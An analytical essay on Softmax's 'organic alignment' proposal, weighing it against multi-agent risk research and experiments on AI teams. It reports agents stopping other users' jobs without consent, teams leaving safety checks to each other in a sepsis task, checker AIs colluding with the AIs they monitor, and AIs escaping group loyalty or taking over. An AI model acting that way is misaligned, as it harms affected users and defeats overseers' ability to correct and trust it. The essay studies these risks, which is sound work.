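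Agarwal's main objection is that the dominance argument is valid but "disastrously incomplete", because it treats everyone else's vote as fixed. If people held the poll repeatedly, they could learn to expect one colour and vote for it. A blue convention is safer when people make mistakes, because nobody dies even if 49 people out of 100 press the wrong button. Under a red convention, five such mistakes would kill five people.

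Agarwal suspects that training on maths and code draws language models towards the dominance argument, but calls the essay's comparison of models inconclusive.

The essay also lists what makes a norm useful. Other agents should be able to predict what its followers will do, and weaker agents should be able to learn it. It should extend predictably to new situations and survive small changes in conditions or in the population. It should be corrigible, meaning that it can change as the population learns, and incentive-compatible, so that it "does not require everyone to be a saint".

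"Always press blue" does well on most of these criteria but fails the last one, since pressing red is never worse for the voter's own survival. The behavior of Köster's agents suggests that a penalty for pressing red could fix this. A blue majority would be difficult to reach, but once it is certain, pressing red no longer protects anyone, so even a small penalty would make blue the better choice for a selfish voter.

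Agarwal uses the name "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution" for the proposal to train agents in social settings, and argues for it by analogy with programming. Language models learned to code by reading code, but they improved greatly once developers trained them on problems where a computer could check the answer. Agarwal expects social reasoning to need similar feedback.

The analogy is weakest on its most important point, which is how to score success. A program can be scored by whether it passes its tests, but the essay doesn't explain how to score whether an agent has reasoned well about others or helped keep cooperation stable. A designer could reward the group's total score, but the scrambled messages and silly rules show how hard it can be to tell from outside what agents have learned.

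### Agents that predict themselves

The dominance argument also assumes that each voter's choice is independent of everyone else's. Agarwal wants to use the training environments to test decision theories that drop this assumption, and gives embedded Bayesian agents as an example. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) developed the idea at Google in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. A standard, "decoupled" agent treats its policy as separate from the world it predicts. An embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about a universe that includes itself, and it predicts its own actions along with everything else. Its choice is then evidence about what similar agents will do.

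In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, suppose an agent expects the other player to make the same choice it does with probability *q*. Cooperating then earns an expected 3*q* points and defecting 5 − 4*q*, so the agent cooperates if *q* is above 5/7. Two copies of the same program can be sure of making the same choice, so they cooperate and earn 3 points each, although neither cares about the other's points.

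This reasoning does not settle the button poll. If all 100 voters think alike, everyone survives, whichever colour they choose. Blue is better only if some people will press it regardless and the others care whether those people live.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents approach an equilibrium in which each does nearly the best it can by its own beliefs. The proof requires those beliefs to give some probability to the universe the agents are in. This is hard to guarantee, because each agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the others, whose behaviour depends on their beliefs about it. The researchers solve the problem for idealised agents that consider every computable universe, which no real computer can do, so Softmax would still need a version it can train.

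### Shared goals or shared rules

Softmax's mission statement describes shared fundamental goals as the essence of alignment. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, argue that a society can be stable without such goals. They compare social progress to sewing a patchwork quilt, in which communities with very different values are the patches, and conventions, sanctions and norms are the stitches. They doubt that rational people would all reach the same ethics even with unlimited time and information, so they treat disagreement as permanent and look for ways to manage it.

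Leibo and colleagues give the example of a legislature. Members of opposing parties disagree about most things, but they can still pass laws if they all follow the rules of the chamber. Some may follow the rules because they think them legitimate, and others out of self-interest or habit. Softmax could reply that the members share a deeper goal, such as the good of the country, but Leibo and colleagues hold that the legislature works whether or not the members share such a goal.

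The two views imply different outcomes when enforcement stops. Agents that share a goal should go on cooperating, while agents that cooperate only because of sanctions should gradually stop. The berry game can't distinguish the two views, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it. In a version where the poison harmed everyone else, researchers could train a group with the taboo, then remove the punishments and see which agents went back to eating the berry.

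Leibo and colleagues offer an argument but no experiment. They acknowledge that an AI might become powerful enough to ignore sanctions, and propose spreading authority across many centres so that no single agent can dominate. This only helps if the centres remain strong enough to restrain such an AI.

Agarwal's essay is closer to Leibo and colleagues' quilt metaphor than to Softmax's own mission statement. It describes ethics as a technology for cooperation among many players, much as they describe norms as social technologies. Agarwal wants norms that work for people who aren't saints, and expects people to keep disagreeing and changing their minds. Embedded Bayesian agents also fit this view, since they can cooperate purely for their own reward.

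The essay does keep some of the mission statement's language. It calls for agents to coordinate on shared goals and takes multicellular life as a model, though it notes that such life also produces cancers. But the "shared success states" agents are meant to recognise are much less demanding than a shared fundamental goal, since two voters who agree about nothing else can both want to survive the poll.

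## Whether cooperation among AIs makes people safer

A group of agents can follow its own norms perfectly and still harm people outside the group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of such groups by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, like two people trying to pass each other who keep stepping to the same side. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, as when rival shops' pricing programs keep prices high.

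Giving agents a shared goal would remove the usual cause of conflict. It would not prevent miscoordination, and it could make collusion easier.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors behind these failures. Agents may have private information, which leads to deception and failed bargains. In a network, a small change to one agent or connection can alter how the whole group behaves. Training and competition can select for bad dispositions. Agents that keep adapting to each other can set off feedback loops. Agents miss out on deals when they can't make credible promises, and they can use credible threats to extort others. Groups of agents also create new openings for attackers. The last factor, emergent agency, is that a group may acquire goals or capabilities that none of its members has.

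Emergent agency is very close to what Softmax hopes to produce. Softmax treats a new individual with its own goals as a sign that alignment has succeeded, whereas Hammond and colleagues see new collective goals as something to monitor. Whether people should welcome such an agent depends on whether its goals include their welfare, and its cohesion is little evidence that they do.

### Softmax's safety argument

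Softmax's argument for organic alignment has four premises:

1. Control fails when the person or rules in charge are wrong, and this happens more often as the AI grows smarter.
2. Agents can learn to share the goal of their group's flourishing.
3. Greater intelligence makes agents better at staying aligned with the group.
4. Agents that stay aligned with each other will also stay aligned with people.

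Softmax calls hierarchical alignment a "deceptive trap" because it works best when the AI is weak and people need alignment least. In *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, an interview recorded in July 2025 for the podcast Complex Systems, Shear rejects both an AI that does what its user says and one that does what its user wants. He has argued elsewhere that any fixed description of good behaviour will fail in situations far from those its writers imagined. An AI that instead obeys a person will eventually receive a bad instruction, and a very powerful AI will carry it out.

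This is a good argument that control can fail, but it doesn't show that control fails more often than the alternative. A more capable AI does more damage when it follows a bad order, but it is also better at spotting the mistake and warning its user. If it accepts correction, people can change the order before the damage becomes permanent. A group of AIs can also be wrong, and people would then need a way to correct it.

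The case against relying on control is stronger when there are many AIs with different owners. Hammond and colleagues, citing Critch and Krueger (2020) among others, point out that aligning each AI with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. Suppose two people hand their choices in the prisoner's dilemma to obedient AIs, each told to earn its owner as many points as possible. Both AIs obey by defecting, so each owner gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would each get if both AIs cooperated.

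A defender of control could reply that both owners prefer 3 points to 1, so a competent assistant would tell its owner this and try to negotiate a binding agreement. That seems right when someone can enforce the agreement and the owners have time to consider it. When AIs act too fast for that, the owners need rules set up in advance. But a rule such as a fine for defecting also works on selfish agents, so this problem is at least as good a reason for cooperative AI research in general as for Softmax's approach.

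### Teams that share a goal

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tests whether teams of AI agents with a common task behave as safely as one agent working alone. In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

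The two targets were incompatible. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases required treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The budget allowed for treating at most 14, which would miss at least half of the cases. The agents knew both targets and had to decide how to weigh lives against money.

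In the single-agent version, one agent wrote the whole program. In the team version, a manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The researchers ran most versions about 30 times with each of five models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

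The pattern reversed in a second task, in which agents wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set where half were misinformation and the most popular articles were mostly false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at 3 points, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse. Across the two tasks, greater capability did not reliably make teams safer, although Softmax expects smarter agents to be better at aligning themselves.

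Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after they adjusted for these behaviours. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker in the news task.

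Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, who was a coder with authority to change any part of the program. A similar combination worked best when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

In another version of the sepsis experiment, the researchers told every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system and to fix any problem, whoever had caused it. This version matters most for Softmax because it came closest to a group in which every member cares about the whole, but it did not close the gap. Softmax could reasonably reply that an instruction is a poor substitute for a goal learned in training. It could also compare the safety lead to an immune cell, since organic alignment allows for specialised roles. But agents that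 share a goal can evidently still leave the work to each other, so Softmax would have to show that its training prevents this.

### Teams that serve different people

Agents that work for different people face a harder problem. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each agent served one user. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for releasing code, urgent patients competing for appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordering food or booking trips together.

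The table gives results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could message each other. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row shows the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving the patient they displaced unbooked.

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
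|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the group bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, or fewer than two agents per team, when teams grew from four agents to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A benchmark that counts only the team's total, as Softmax's first one does, would therefore reward behaviour that the other users would probably resent.

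In the group bookings, the special request almost always reached the agent that placed the final order, but often too late for the agent to read it before ordering. When the researchers reran bookings that Opus 5 teams had got wrong, 73% came out right with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% without the block. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. A team lead did help with the computing budget. For the clinic teams, clear instructions to every agent were enough for them to do better than their coordinators.

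These results bear on whether agents would do better if they shared a group's goals. The coordinator has to balance everyone's requests, so its advantage suggests that sharing goals could help a lot. But the coordinator also sees all the information in one place, and the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects. In the clinic scenarios that spread a patient's details over several calls, Opus 5 teams often failed to book patients even when the acting agent had every relevant fact, so access to information can't be the whole explanation. In the group bookings, though, caring about everyone wouldn't have helped an agent act on a message it hadn't read.

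Neither study tested Softmax's method. Both changed the instructions, roles or tools of existing language models, whereas Softmax wants agents to acquire shared goals through training.

### Caring or merely cooperating

Even if Softmax's training produced agents that worked together well, they might be cooperating only because it benefits them. This matters for safety because such agents will stop cooperating once they can do better alone, and a very capable AI is more likely to reach that point.

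Shear's answer draws on the idea of an attractor, a state that a system returns to after a disturbance. He told Complex Systems that cells try to remain part of the body, and that a cell exposed to something likely to turn it cancerous will kill itself first. A dog, unlike a cell, experiences itself as part of a pack. People can also ask whether they are in the right group, and can join or leave on purpose. Shear thinks a safe AI needs at least this ability, because it will have to deal with many overlapping groups whose alliances change. However, an AI with this ability could also decide to stop being part of humanity.

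Softmax has sponsored research that might help detect such groups by measuring how much each level of a system, such as a person or a family, adds to predictions of the system's behavior. Shear looks for loops in which the parts consistently influence each other, and holds that being part of a whole means being easier to predict as part of it. He admits that the method still takes too much computing.

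Even a fast version of the measure would leave the main question open. Two selfish players who copy each other's last move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma also influence each other consistently, so the measure could identify them as a pair without showing whether either would keep cooperating once cheating became profitable.

### Cancer and coups

Shear accepts that organic alignment would sometimes fail. He compares its failures to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups. In a coup, whoever takes the top position controls everything below it. A cancer starts when one part stops serving the whole, and the rest of the body has a chance to contain it. On this view, an AI that tries to grow until it controls everything is already cancerous.

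The drawback is that every agent has to keep itself aligned all the time. Suppose a group has 1,000 agents and each has a 0.1% chance of turning against the group in a given year. If these failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The group therefore needs a defence as well as good members. Shear agrees, and compares this defence to the police and the immune system. He sees both as backstops for the exceptions, because most people don't want to be criminals.

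Whether a loyal majority of AIs can protect people depends on how much damage one agent can do before the others stop it. Bodies can usually survive a few bad cells because a single cell is weak. If attacking is much easier than defending, for example because one AI can release a dangerous virus, a loyal majority may not be enough.

The comparison with cancer also relies on failures being mostly independent. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can easily copy AI systems, and warn that similar agents may fail together. If the 1,000 agents are copies with the same hidden flaw, the chance of a failure in a year might be only 0.1%, but all of them would fail at once. That would look much more like a coup, with no healthy agents left to act as the immune system. Softmax would need agents that don't share the same flaws, and training them all in one environment might make that difficult.

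Agarwal is more cautious. He thinks it may be safer to have many agents with limited power, held in check by reputation, audits and institutions, than a single dominant AI, because with only one, people may have just one chance to get alignment right. But he concedes that groups of living things have a bad record that includes cancers, evolutionary arms races, mass slavery and factory farming. Competing AIs might also learn to defect and hide their motives faster, and settle into group behaviour that is harder to steer.

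Agarwal's fallback argument is that a world of many AIs may be coming anyway, so it makes sense to prepare for it. This is more convincing than the claim that such a world would be safer. It justifies research on cooperation, but it isn't a reason to prefer many AIs to a single AI.

### From loyalty to each other to loyalty to people

The premise that matters most for people is that AIs aligned with each other will also stay aligned with them. Suppose two AIs can make a deal that earns each of them 2 points and costs a person 5. Let *k* be the weight each AI gives to the other's points and *h* the weight it gives to the person's. To each AI, the deal is worth

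2 + 2*k* − 5*h*

Two AIs that don't care about each other refuse the deal if *h* is above 0.4. If they value each other's points as much as their own, they refuse only if *h* is above 0.8. Caring about each other therefore makes the harmful deal more attractive to them, unless they also come to care more about people. Softmax is in effect betting that the same training will increase both kinds of concern, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee.

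Better cooperation also makes AIs better at colluding. Some safety methods use one AI to check another's work, and Hammond and colleagues warn that the two might collude. A checker that colludes with the AI it checks is worse than no checker, because people will rely on it. In 2026, OpenAI agents cooperated on a security task before the intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Paliskara and colleagues count the intrusion among the serious harms that multi-agent systems have already caused.

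Critics have also asked whether AIs that are aligned with each other might come to see people as parasites on their group. Shear's account of human history gives some reason to worry. He told Complex Systems that humans took over the planet because they coordinate better than other animals, and that other species had better hope to be "inside the thing that humans like". If AIs come to coordinate better than people, people will be in the same position as those species.

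Shear replies that an organically aligned AI would understand itself as part of humanity and want to remain part of it. This describes success, but people would still need a way to tell whether they had achieved it. In its summary of "Origins of Trust", an October 2026 essay by Bloomin and Shear, Softmax observes that every alignment plan ends with AI systems that people trust. Seeing AIs treat each other well gives people little reason to trust them, since gangs and cartels can treat their members well too.

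Shear also says that no AI can be aligned with everyone. He expects an AI to be aligned first with the people it is most connected to, and then with a wider network around them. An AI that belongs to one community may side with it against another, so even successful organic alignment could reproduce human conflicts, but with more powerful participants.

Softmax's main reason to expect AIs to include people is mutual dependence. AIs currently depend on people for electricity, chips and maintenance, but this dependence will shrink as AIs and robots take over more of the work. Dependence may not be enough even while it lasts. In slavery and factory farming, both on Agarwal's list, a well-coordinated group depended on people or animals for its living but did not come to share the goal of their flourishing.
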